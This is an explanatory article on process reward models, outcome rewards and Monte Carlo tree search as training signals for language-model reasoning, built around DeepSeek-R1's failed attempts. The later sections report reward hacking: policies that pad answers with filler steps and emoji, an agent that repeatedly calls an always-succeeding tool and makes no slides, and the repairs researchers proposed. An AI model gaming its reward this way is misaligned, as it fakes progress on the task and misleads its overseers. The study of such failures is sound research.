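# Process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search as training signals for language-model reasoning: reward hacking and local optima

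## What are process rewards, outcome rewards and tree search, and why use them in training?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by giving its actions numerical scores and making high-scoring actions more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use it to improve their models' reasoning, meaning the ability to work through a mathematics or programming problem in several written steps and reach a correct result. The simplest method is to score only the final answer, which is called an outcome reward. Developers can also train a second model, called a process reward model (PRM), to score each step of the solution. They can also borrow a method from chess and Go programs, searching through a branching tree of partial solutions and training the model on what the search finds. The usual algorithm for this is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS).

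Around 2023 many researchers expected step scores and tree search to beat plain outcome rewards. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that neither method had worked for it at scale. It had just trained a strong reasoning model on outcome rewards.

### One problem, four answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and one is drawn at random according to those probabilities. The model is therefore a policy, meaning a rule that turns the text so far into probabilities for what comes next.

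Suppose an adult ticket costs 12 euros and a child's ticket costs half as much. How much do two adults and three children pay? A correct solution might have four steps: a child's ticket costs 6 euros, two adults pay 24, three children pay 18, and the total is 42.

Training on the question starts by sampling several completions, called rollouts, from the policy. They differ because each token is drawn at random. A checker compares each final answer with 42 and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The training algorithm then computes each answer's advantage, which is how much better it did than a baseline, and updates the model's weights in proportion to that advantage.

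The baseline is where training methods differ. The older standard, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an extra network, a value model, to predict the final reward from a partial solution. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no value model and uses the other answers to the same question as the baseline. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

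$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If one of four answers is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. The correct answer gets $0.75 / 0.433 \approx 1.73$ and each wrong answer gets $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$.

| Answer | What happens in it | Result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
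| A | All four steps are right | 42 | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | Right until step 3, where 3 × 6 becomes 16 | 40 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | Right until step 4, where 24 + 18 becomes 32 | 32 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | Charges the children full price from step 1 | 60 | 0 | −0.58 |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes a large weight. One correct answer among sixteen would get an advantage of about 3.87. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the question provides no training signal.

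For the update, DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, maximized the following quantity, averaged over questions:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big)$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Raising $\rho$ for answer A increases the total, and so does lowering it for B, C and D. The clipping removes further gain once $\rho$ has moved $\varepsilon$ away from 1 in the favourable direction, which limits how much a single update changes the policy. The last term penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions per update, and trained its first reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for 10,400 updates.

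$A_i$ is the same for every step of an answer, so the update penalizes the correct steps 1 and 2 of answer B as heavily as the faulty multiplication in step 3. If answer A had reached 42 through two mistakes that cancelled out, the update would have reinforced both. Deciding how much each step contributed to the result is the problem of credit assignment. Outcome rewards solve this problem statistically. Over many groups, rewarded answers often use half-price child tickets and rarely use full-price ones, so the model becomes more likely to read the question correctly. But this takes many samples, and longer solutions require more.

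### Checkers, outcome models and process models

The reward in the ticket example is a verifiable reward, meaning that a fixed rule computes it. DeepSeek's rules required mathematical answers in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a program could compare them with the known results. For competition programming, a compiler and a set of test cases checked the code. DeepSeek added a second reward, weighted equally, for putting the reasoning between the proper tags. Such rules take little compute and their results are hard to dispute, but they need problems whose answers somebody already knows or can test.

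Where there is no such rule, a learned model can stand in. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, define an outcome reward model (ORM) as a function $r = R_\theta(p, \tau)$ that takes a problem $p$ and a whole solution $\tau$ and returns one number. A PRM returns a number for each step,

$$r_i = R_\theta(p, \tau_{1:i-1}, \tau_i),$$

judging step $\tau_i$ in the light of the steps before it. Both are usually language models themselves, with further training on labelled solutions. With a label $y$ of 1 for good and 0 for bad, and a prediction $r$ between 0 and 1, the standard training penalty is $-[y \log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)]$. A prediction of 0.9 for a good step costs 0.11, and a prediction of 0.1 for the same step costs 2.30. An ORM pays this once per solution and a PRM once per step.

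A step may be a line, a paragraph or a stretch of text defined by some other rule, and the choice is partly a matter of convention. Liu and colleagues list defining a step as one of the difficulties of building PRMs, because models write in such different styles.

A PRM has two main uses. One is best-of-$N$ selection, in which an unchanged policy writes $N$ answers and the PRM picks the best. To compare answers, researchers combine each answer's step scores into a single number, either by multiplying them or by taking the lowest. If the steps of answer B score 0.98, 0.97, 0.10 and 0.30, the product is about 0.03 and the minimum is 0.10. With either method, B loses to an answer whose steps all score above 0.9.

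The other use is training, where the step scores serve as rewards for updating the policy. These rewards are dense, meaning that they arrive at many points in a solution and not just at the end. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a version of GRPO for step rewards in which the advantage at a given point is the sum of the normalized rewards of the steps that follow. Two steps in the same answer can therefore get different advantages, whereas the outcome version gives every step in an answer the same advantage.

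### Where step labels come from

Training a PRM requires thousands of solutions whose steps have been labelled, either by people or automatically. The best-known human-labelled dataset comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI. Labellers read model-written solutions to competition-style problems from the MATH dataset. They marked each step positive, negative (wrong or unreasonable) or neutral (ambiguous, for example technically valid but a poor idea). They were given the correct final answer but no worked solution, to avoid biasing them towards one route. In the main phase they stopped at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

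To avoid using labels on obvious mistakes, the OpenAI team mostly showed its labellers "convincing" wrong answers. These were solutions that reached a false result but that the current PRM rated highly, so the PRM must have scored at least one step in each wrongly. In a smaller experiment, the team estimated that choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

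Even so, people who can judge competition mathematics line by line are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with rollouts. Their procedure cuts a solution off after the step in question and has a language model, the "completer", finish it $N$ times. A rule then checks the $N$ final answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ against the correct answer $a^*$. Soft estimation labels the step with the fraction that come out right,

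$$y^{\mathrm{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*],$$

while hard estimation gives it a 1 if at least one completion is right and a 0 otherwise. Cut answer B off after step 2, with the adults' 24 euros correctly worked out, and perhaps six of eight completions reach 42. The soft label is 0.75 and the hard label 1. Cut it off after step 3, with the children paying 16, and perhaps none do, so both labels are 0.

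Wang and colleagues used eight completions per step to label about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems, which are grade-school word problems, and 270,000 solutions to MATH problems. They trained their PRM on the hard labels, mainly because these fit an ordinary language-model training pipeline. The hard labels were 86% accurate on 160 steps that they also labelled by hand, using four completions from a 70-billion-parameter completer.

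Human labels and rollout labels measure slightly different things, even when both are accurate. Liu and colleagues distinguish labels of correctness from labels of value. A human labeller judges whether a step is correct, while a rollout label estimates how likely the completer is to succeed from that step. The rollout label therefore depends on the completer as well as the step, and a weak completer can fail even after a correct step.

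### Monte Carlo tree search

MCTS, which Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006 for Go, also uses rollouts from partial solutions. In a game, the root of the tree is the current position and each branch is a legal move. In the ticket problem, the root is the question, each node is a partial solution, and each branch is a possible next step. The algorithm grows this tree by repeating four stages.

Selection starts at the root and walks down the existing tree, choosing one branch at every node, until it reaches a node at the edge. Expansion then adds one or more new nodes there; with a language model, these are next steps that the policy samples. Simulation estimates how good a new node is, in the original algorithm by playing on at random to the end of the game and noting who won. For a language model the counterpart is to complete the solution and check the answer. Many later systems skip the playout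 and ask a neural network for an estimate, and *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of such systems, accordingly calls this stage evaluation. Backpropagation carries the result back up the path to the root, adding one to the visit count of every node along the way and adjusting its average value. (The word has another meaning in neural-network training, unrelated to this one.)

Selection needs a rule, because two sensible aims pull against each other: going back to branches that have done well, and trying branches about which little is known. In 2006 Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, adapted a formula from the mathematics of gambling machines. A player facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts has the same dilemma, and they treated every node of the tree as such a row. The resulting rule is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". In the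 notation that Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, use for language models, it picks the step

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\left[\,Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}\;\right]$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of taking step $a$ from partial solution $s$, $N(s)$ counts the visits to $s$, $N(s,a)$ counts how often the search took $a$ from there, and the constant $c$ sets the weight of exploration.

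Suppose the search has passed through a node ten times. Eight times it took step X, and six of those attempts ended in a correct answer, so $Q = 0.75$. Twice it took step Y, with one success, so $Q = 0.5$. With $c = 1$, X scores $0.75 + 0.54 = 1.29$ and Y scores $0.5 + 1.07 = 1.57$, so the search tries Y again despite its lower success rate. With $c = 0.1$, the scores are 0.80 and 0.61, so it stays with X. The right value of $c$ depends on the problem and the computing power available. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) advises more exploration when more computing power is available, and gives 1 and 0.1 as typical starting values in Go programs and 5 for AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

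Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, for problems with a fixed number of actions in each state and a fixed maximum length, the probability that UCT chooses a wrong action at the root falls to zero as the number of simulations grows. This is because the logarithm in UCT's formula keeps rising, so the search never abandons a branch for good. The proof does not guarantee a correct choice after any particular number of simulations.

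### How AlphaZero learned from its own search

MCTS searches from one position, picks a move, and discards the tree, so by itself it does not change the model. DeepMind's AlphaZero used the search to generate training data, and researchers working on language models had this example in mind.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained a single network with two outputs. For a position $s$ it gives a vector $\mathbf{p}$ of move probabilities, which is a policy, and a number $v$ that predicts the result of the game, which is a value. Both guide the search, which favours moves with high probability, high value and few visits so far. When the search ends, the share of visits that each move received forms a new probability vector, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. AlphaZero draws its move from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$,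 plays the game out against itself in the same manner, and records the result $z$ as −1, 0 or +1. Training then minimizes

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the value towards the actual result, the second pulls the policy towards the search's distribution of visits, and the third keeps the weights $\theta$ small (this $c$ is not the exploration constant). For example, if the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search divides 100 visits among them as 20, 70 and 10, the network trains towards 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. It learns to propose moves immediately that previously took a search to find. The next search starts from better proposals and value estimates, so it can find even better moves.

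AlphaZero started from random play, given only the rules of chess. It overtook Stockfish, the leading chess program of the time, after four hours of training, although it used 5,000 specialized chips to generate the self-play games. The fully trained version was unbeaten in a 100-game match against Stockfish. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed the search to the few lines worth pursuing.

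### Why researchers expected both to help

The first argument for step rewards was about credit assignment. Lightman and colleagues argued that because most sampled solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, learning that a solution's first four steps are right and its fifth is wrong is much more informative than learning only that the solution is wrong. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) formally define process supervision as revealing the reward of every step, and outcome supervision as revealing only the total. They add that step feedback is also appealing because it can catch a solution that goes wrong in the middle but still reaches the correct answer.

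Lightman and colleagues had a fixed model write up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, then used different scoring methods to select one solution per problem. Their PRM, built from GPT-4, selected a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. It outperformed both an ORM and a majority vote over the final answers, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, the PRM was correct on 72.9%, the ORM on 63.8% and the majority vote on 61.3%.

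Because the two large scorers had learned from different data, the team ran a more controlled comparison with small models. They used identical sets of solutions and varied only the labels, which came from the large PRM instead of human judges. Step labels gave better results at every dataset size. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues had found little difference between the two kinds of supervision on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues attributed this to that study's smaller number of step labels.

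They also saw a safety advantage. Rewarding steps directly encourages reasoning that people have approved, whereas rewarding results might teach a model to get the result by any means. Safer methods often reduce performance, a loss called the alignment tax. Here the safer method seemed to perform better, making the tax negative.

All of this evidence concerned selection. Lightman and colleagues called training the solution-writing model with reinforcement learning a natural next step, but deliberately did not do it.

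Within months, Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, using PPO with a PRM reward after every step. Its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. The same training with an ORM reached 81.8% and 31.3%. LLaMA2-7B showed the same order with similar margins. The gains are real, but only about one to two and a half points over the ORM. The experiment did not settle whether step scores beat a verifiable reward, because it compared the PRM with a learned outcome model rather than a rule that checks the answer. Before the reinforcement learning, using the PRM to choose among Mistral-7B's sampled MATH answers gave higher accuracy than a majority vote, 37.3% against 35.1%. Afterwards it gave lower accuracy, 41.1% against 42.3%. Wang and colleagues suspected that the PRM was no longer good enough to judge the stronger policy.

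The argument for tree search was a good analogy with AlphaZero. When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a checker can mark each finished solution right or wrong, much as a game ends in a win or a loss. The language model already proposes next steps, as AlphaZero's policy output proposes moves, and a value model or PRM can score an unfinished solution as AlphaZero's value output scores a position. Search should then find correct solutions that the policy would rarely write on its own, and training on them should make the policy more likely to write them. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that take this approach, fine-tuning the policy, the reward model or both on the solutions that the search finds.

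PRMs and MCTS could also improve each other. Wang and colleagues took their definition of a good step, its potential to lead to the correct answer, from MCTS. The rollouts in a search tree also yield step labels as a by-product, and these could train a better PRM to guide the next search.

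## What did DeepSeek report, and how much does it show?

DeepSeek released *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025, and Nature published a revised version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, that September. Both versions include about a page on PRMs and MCTS under the heading "Unsuccessful Attempts", which is in the supplement of the Nature version. DeepSeek says that it met these failures early in the project, and that they do not show that either method is incapable of producing a good reasoning model.

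### The objections to process reward models

DeepSeek's first objection is that it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. The ticket problem divides easily into four steps, but R1-Zero's answers grew to thousands of tokens during training and often went back over earlier reasoning. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" in the answers and found that they became five to seven times as frequent over the training run. Because a paragraph that opens with "wait" may undo the three before it, line breaks don't reliably show where one step ends and the next begins.

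Even with the steps marked out, judging them is hard. DeepSeek says that automatic labelling may be too unreliable and that human labelling is too slow to scale up. *DeepSeekMath* cites an estimate that about 20% of the human labels in PRM800K are wrong, although trained annotators made them. Judging is harder still when a model writes a false step and later corrects it. A human labeller would mark the step wrong, but rollouts from that point might mostly reach the right answer.

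The third objection is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing better at the intended task. Training makes a policy more likely to write whatever its scorer rates highly, including steps rated highly by mistake. DeepSeek writes that a model-based PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining the PRM to keep up takes extra computing power and complicates the whole process. For the first claim it cites a 2022 paper by Gao, Schulman and Hilton on over-optimizing reward models, which studied scorers of whole answers, not of steps. Elsewhere, *DeepSeek-R1* explains why R1-Zero used no learned reward model of either kind, and there it says only that such a model "may suffer from reward hacking". A laboratory's own runs can support this weaker claim, but they can't show that hacking is inevitable.

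DeepSeek's conclusion is milder than its objections. It accepts that a PRM is good at picking the best of several answers and at guiding a search. In its large-scale training experiments, however, the PRM's advantages were limited compared with the computing power it used. DeepSeek does not report that training with a PRM collapsed, or that the resulting policy scored below one trained on outcome rewards.

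### The tree-search attempt

DeepSeek modeled its MCTS experiment on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. It prompted its language model to write tags that divided an answer into reasoning steps, so that the search could branch at each step. A previously trained value model guided the search for answers to a collection of questions. DeepSeek then trained the "actor" (the policy) and the value model on the resulting question-answer pairs, and repeated the cycle with the updated models.

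This differs from AlphaZero, whose policy is trained on the share of search visits each move received, including the rejected moves. DeepSeek mentions only the question-answer pairs. If those were the whole training signal, most of the search's information about the other branches went unused.

DeepSeek names two obstacles. One is the size of the search space. A chess position usually offers a few dozen legal moves, but a piece of text can continue in an enormous number of ways. DeepSeek therefore limited how many times the search could extend each node, and found that this could leave the model stuck in a local optimum, a solution that small changes cannot improve even though better ones exist. For example, if the limit is two and the model charges the children full price in both sampled first steps, the search can reach 42 only if a later step happens to correct the mistake.

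The other obstacle is the value model. It guides every step of the search, so its errors affect everything the search produces. DeepSeek found it inherently difficult to train a value model that was accurate at each step. AlphaGo kept improving because its value model kept improving, but DeepSeek could not reproduce that cycle with text.

DeepSeek's doubts about MCTS, like those about PRMs, concern its use in training. It says that MCTS can improve answers when the model is used, given a pre-trained value model. The Nature supplement lists MCTS among the methods that could complement the finished DeepSeek-R1, which sometimes gets stuck in a wrong line of reasoning. The supplement reports that a simpler method, majority voting, raised R1's accuracy on one mathematics exam from 79.8% to 86.7%, but it gives no corresponding result for MCTS.

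### What DeepSeek did instead

R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions to imitate. They prompted it to write out its reasoning and then an answer, without recommending any particular way of reasoning. They trained it with the two rule-based rewards described earlier, one for a correct result and one for the proper format.

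DeepSeek tracked progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, using pass@1, the average share of single attempts that reach the correct answer. R1-Zero rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to the revised paper; the January version had given a final score of 71.0%. The average human competitor scored 37.8%. On the hardest level of the MATH dataset, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from about 55% to about 90%.

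The run used 512 H800 GPUs for about 198 hours, which DeepSeek prices at $202,000. Each update involved 512 answers, and a PRM would have had to read them all and score every step, whereas matching a boxed number against a known result takes almost no computation. DeepSeek's complaint about overhead is therefore plausible, although DeepSeek does not say how much computing power its PRM used.

R1-Zero showed that a large model can reach this level without step scores or tree search. A single successful run is not enough to establish whether either would have taken it further or got it there with fewer samples. Pass@1 counts only final answers, so it does not measure whether the steps are sound. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all* quotes a related caution from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who thinks people have read too much human-like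 thinking into the model's output.

### The hacking that DeepSeek did document

The Nature supplement has a graph labelled "Reward hacking", but it concerns a learned reward model for helpfulness, which judges whole responses, so it doesn't supply the missing evidence about PRMs. DeepSeek used this reward model as part of training the final DeepSeek-R1, to make it useful for general requests. Over about 700 training updates, the helpfulness reward climbs while the language model's success rate on problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, declines within a range of roughly 36% to 28%.

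This is a case of a policy earning more reward from a learned model while getting worse at something its developers cared about. DeepSeek responded by using preference rewards only in the last 400 updates. But the helpfulness scorer was not meant to measure programming skill, so some divergence between the two curves is unsurprising. A mathematical PRM is trained on correctness labels, so for the same failure to occur, the policy would have to find errors in how the PRM scores correctness, which is also what the test measures. The graph makes that kind of failure more plausible but doesn't demonstrate it.

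DeepSeek's other experience suggests that some learned scorers are more vulnerable to reward hacking than others. It found two kinds of reward robust against hacking: fixed rules, and language models that compare an answer with a known correct one. The second kind is a neural network, like a PRM, but it has a reference to check against. DeepSeek found it most effective for short, well-defined answers. A PRM usually has no such reference for an intermediate step, so it must score the step from what it has learned, which makes it easier for the policy to exploit its errors.

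### What the report leaves out

DeepSeek leaves out basic facts about both failed attempts. It does not give the size of the policy, the source of the step labels, the number of training updates or the final accuracy. It does not say whether the PRM's scores replaced the accuracy reward or were added to it, or how it combined the step scores. It shows no example of a hacked solution. For MCTS, it does not give the limit on extensions or say whether it tried a higher one.

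Peer review did not fill these gaps. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that R1 was thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review, and that DeepSeek clarified technical details in response to reviewers. The supplement now has 16 figures and 29 tables, including a comparison of PPO with GRPO and an experiment that removes a reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek was therefore willing to publish tests of its design choices, but none of these tests concerns PRMs or MCTS.

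The most serious omission is the size of the models used in the PRM and MCTS experiments. Early in the project, DeepSeek trained models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both became repetitive as their answers grew longer. Reinforcement learning brought large gains only in models with at least 32 billion parameters. If DeepSeek tried PRMs or MCTS on the small models, it tried them where its eventual method also failed. Its reference to "large-scale" training suggests that at least the PRM experiments used larger models, but DeepSeek does not say so explicitly. Size was not the only factor. In another experiment, DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics, for about 10,000 updates, and it reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version tuned to follow instructions.

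Still, the report deserves to be taken seriously, because DeepSeek's researchers knew PRMs well and had a strong incentive to make one work. *DeepSeek-R1* counts Math-Shepherd, the method of labelling steps by rollouts, among the team's own earlier work. Math-Shepherd's first author, Peiyi Wang, is also one of the two people whom DeepSeek credits with showing that outcome rewards produce long chains of reasoning. Even without supporting data, the team's failure to get enough benefit from a PRM is useful evidence of what other laboratories can expect, but it does not identify the cause.

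### DeepSeek's earlier result in favour of step scores

A year before R1, DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeekMath* had reported the opposite result. The researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model by several methods and tested it on GSM8K and MATH. GRPO with step scores did better than GRPO with one score per answer, and both did better than a method that reinforced all correct answers equally and never penalized wrong ones.

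Both versions of GRPO took their rewards from learned models. The experiment therefore showed that a PRM could beat a learned outcome scorer, but it didn't test a PRM against GRPO with the rule-based reward later used to train R1-Zero. The reinforce-only method did use a rule to check answers, but it differed from GRPO in how it treated errors as well as in where its rewards came from.

| | DeepSeekMath comparison, 2024 | PRM attempt reported with R1, 2025 |
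|---|---|---|
| Size of policy | 1.3 billion parameters | Not stated |
| Alternative to step scores | Learned score for the whole answer | Not stated |
| Evidence given | Accuracy curves on GSM8K and MATH | None |
| Finding | Step scores did better | Benefits too small for the computing power used |

The answers were also much shorter. DeepSeek capped outputs at 1,024 tokens in the project's main run, which used a 7-billion-parameter model, and at 32,768 tokens when it later trained a 32-billion-parameter model by the R1-Zero method. A one-page solution to a school word problem usually has recognizable steps and few reversals, so two of DeepSeek's three objections to PRMs are much weaker for such solutions.

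DeepSeek's third objection in 2025 was to the resources needed to retrain reward models, but DeepSeekMath had already reported retraining one successfully for a smaller model. Because an old reward model may no longer be able to judge a policy that has changed, DeepSeek generated new training data from the current policy, continued training the reward model on this data mixed with 10% of the older examples, and then resumed training the policy. Two rounds of this improved results on both benchmarks, with most of the gain in the first. The two reports are compatible if step scores help less, or require more resources, as answers become longer and training runs larger. DeepSeek has not published an experiment that varies these factors one at a time.

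### Kimi k1.5 reached a similar result by a similar route

In the same month as the R1 release, *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) described a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that used no MCTS, value function or PRM. Its reported score on AIME 2024 was 77.5%, almost the same as R1-Zero's. Since two laboratories reached a high level with simple outcome rewards, it is unlikely that R1-Zero's success depended on something specific to DeepSeek's set-up.

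Du and colleagues also had a conceptual reason for leaving out the value function. Suppose a model working on the ticket problem first charges the children full price, gets 60, then notices the error and corrects the total to 42. An accurate value function would estimate a lower chance of success after the error, and training would then make the error less likely. With an outcome reward, the whole solution earns 1, including the error and the recovery. Du and colleagues consider this an advantage because a model learns to solve hard problems by trying things, finding that they fail and recovering.

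The argument is only partly convincing. The same value function would rise when the model corrected the error, so training would discourage the error and reinforce the correction. On an easy problem, that seems better than rewarding both. The tradeoff is worse on hard problems, where nobody can tell in advance which attempts will fail and a model that avoids every doubtful step may never find the solution. Whether the penalty does more harm than good is an empirical question, and DeepSeek's success without a value function does not answer it.

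The Kimi team still used a learned model to decide whether a final answer matched the reference answer, since the same mathematical result can be written in many forms. It also removed questions whose answers a model could easily guess, because a policy can exploit outcome rewards too.

### Practice since then

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is now a standard method. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes part of GRPO's success to its focus on tasks that have such rewards. For tasks such as writing, which have no reliable checker, DeepSeek relied on human-made examples and kept reinforcement learning to a few hundred updates.

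Academic researchers continue to develop step-level signals. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) adds what it calls verifiable process supervision to GRPO. One of its Qwen mathematics models averaged 43.6% over four benchmarks, 27.7 percentage points higher than before reinforcement learning. S-GRPO, another method with step-level supervision, reached 39.1%. The gap between the two methods shows that the design of the step signal matters, but it doesn't show that GRPO-VPS outperforms outcome rewards. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (November 2026) proposed another PRM for reinforcement learning.

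These are research proposals, and they do not show what the large laboratories use in their own training runs. DeepSeek, at least, was still using learned judges of reasoning in late 2025, when it trained DeepSeekMath-V2 with a model that grades whole proofs.

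## Why does adding up step scores reward padding?

DeepSeek published no example of a solution that exploited its PRM. Other researchers have published several, and in many of them the policy pads its answers with steps that earn reward without helping to solve the problem. This can happen even when the PRM scores most steps sensibly, because reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards for individual steps.

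A step's return is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the solution, and training makes steps with unusually high returns more likely. Suppose that a right answer to the ticket problem adds a success reward of 5, and that each step also adds its PRM score, about 0.9 for a sound step. A correct four-step solution then totals 4 × 0.9 + 5 = 8.6. A four-step solution with a wrong answer doesn't get the 5, but six filler steps at 0.9 each add 5.4. If the PRM misses the mistake and gives the faulty step 0.9 too, the padded solution totals 9.0. If the PRM gives that step 0.1, a seventh filler step brings the total to 9.1.

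Filler can be a true statement, such as "A child's ticket costs 6 euros, as found above," so a PRM trained on correctness labels should score it highly. Rollout labels have a similar weakness, because restating a fact barely changes the chance of finishing correctly. The filler step therefore gets the same good label as the step before it.

A policy could also answer correctly and pad its solution, for a total return of 14.0. But correctness adds at most 5, while padding can add as much as the length limit allows. Once sampled answers differ by dozens of steps, most of the variation in their returns comes from length, and the success reward has little influence on the update.

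### A model that learned to pad

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, ran this experiment with a weight of 5 on success and 1 on each step score. They used PPO to train their main policy, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. They built the PRM from the same model and labelled its training data with the Math-Shepherd method, using rollouts from a larger model.

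Before training, the policy solved 24.90% of the MATH test problems with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Training on the success reward alone raised this to 30.58%. Training on the success reward plus the summed PRM scores instead lowered accuracy from 24.90% to 11.16% after one pass through the training questions.

Meanwhile its solutions grew longer and broke into many short steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. In one sample, the task was to find the tenth term of a number sequence. The answer opened with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", and its first five steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Three steps near the end (an emoji, "ready" and "nothing") scored 0.20, 0.12 and 0.13. The whole answer's return was 146.42, of which the first five steps contributed 4.78 and the success reward at most 5. Since no step can score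 above 1, the answer must have contained more than 130 further steps.

The PRM rated the junk steps at the end as poor, with scores such as 0.12 on a scale from 0 (bad) to 1 (good). But when the scores are added up, a step that scores 0.12 still raises the policy's total reward, while stopping adds nothing. Because the scale has no negative numbers, a PRM can rank steps correctly and still reward bad ones.

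Normalizing the scores, as DeepSeekMath did, gives below-average steps a negative reward. In Gao and colleagues' test, this only delayed the collapse. Greedy accuracy fell from 29.66% after two passes through the data to 12.36% after five. They do not explain why, but above-average steps still earn a positive reward after the average is subtracted, so a policy can raise its total by padding with them. DeepSeekMath's good results with normalized step scores may therefore have depended partly on how long training lasted.

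Adding up step rewards can encourage padding even without a PRM. *Learning to Present* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained to make business presentations with software tools, earning a bonus of 0.01 for each successful call. One tool reviewed the slides made so far and returned a success message whatever their state. The tools that made slides could fail and lose reward. After 200 updates, the model completed 95.8% of its assignments. After 1,000 updates, it called the review tool on all 35 turns and made no slides, for a total reward of 0.35. The paper also attributes the failure to the lack of a penalty for drifting from the original model and the use of only two answers per comparison.

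### Clip and Delta

Two simple remedies are to penalize length and to average the step scores. Gao and colleagues tested both on altered copies of a correct solution. They added nonsense steps such as "Step done" at the end, repeated a middle step, or repeated the last sentence, then checked whether the altered copy scored higher than the original.

Even with a penalty for each step, adding nonsense steps or repeating middle steps still raised the total score, because filler adds to the total whenever its score exceeds the penalty. Averaging the step scores limits the total but still rewards padding. Steps scoring 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 average 0.825, and every added step scoring 0.95 raises that average. With enough copies of the last sentence, the padded solution scored higher than the original under both methods.

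Gao and colleagues proposed two other repairs. Clip chooses a threshold $\eta$, subtracts it from every step score, and caps the result at zero. Writing $s_k$ for the PRM's score of step $k$, the reward is

$$r_k = \min(s_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

With $\eta = 0.9$, a step scoring 0.98 gets a reward of 0 and a step scoring 0.12 gets −0.78. Filler steps can therefore only lower the total or leave it unchanged, and only success brings a positive reward.

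Delta pays each step the difference between its own score and the next one's. For a solution of $K$ steps,

$$r_k = \begin{cases} s_k - s_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1\\ s_{K-1} & \text{if } k = K-1\\ 0 & \text{if } k = K\end{cases}$$

The last step needs no PRM reward because the success reward already covers it. When the algorithm adds up the rewards from step $k$ onwards, every score except the first cancels:

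$$(s_k - s_{k+1}) + (s_{k+1} - s_{k+2}) + \dots + (s_{K-2} - s_{K-1}) + s_{K-1} = s_k$$

So each step before the last gets its own score plus the success reward, no matter how many steps follow it. The table below applies the three rules to answer B, the wrong ticket solution whose steps scored 0.98, 0.97, 0.10 and 0.30. The success reward is zero, and the Clip threshold is 0.9.

| Step | PRM score | Return when summed | Clip reward | Return with Clip | Delta reward | Return with Delta |
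|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 2.35 | 0 | −1.40 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
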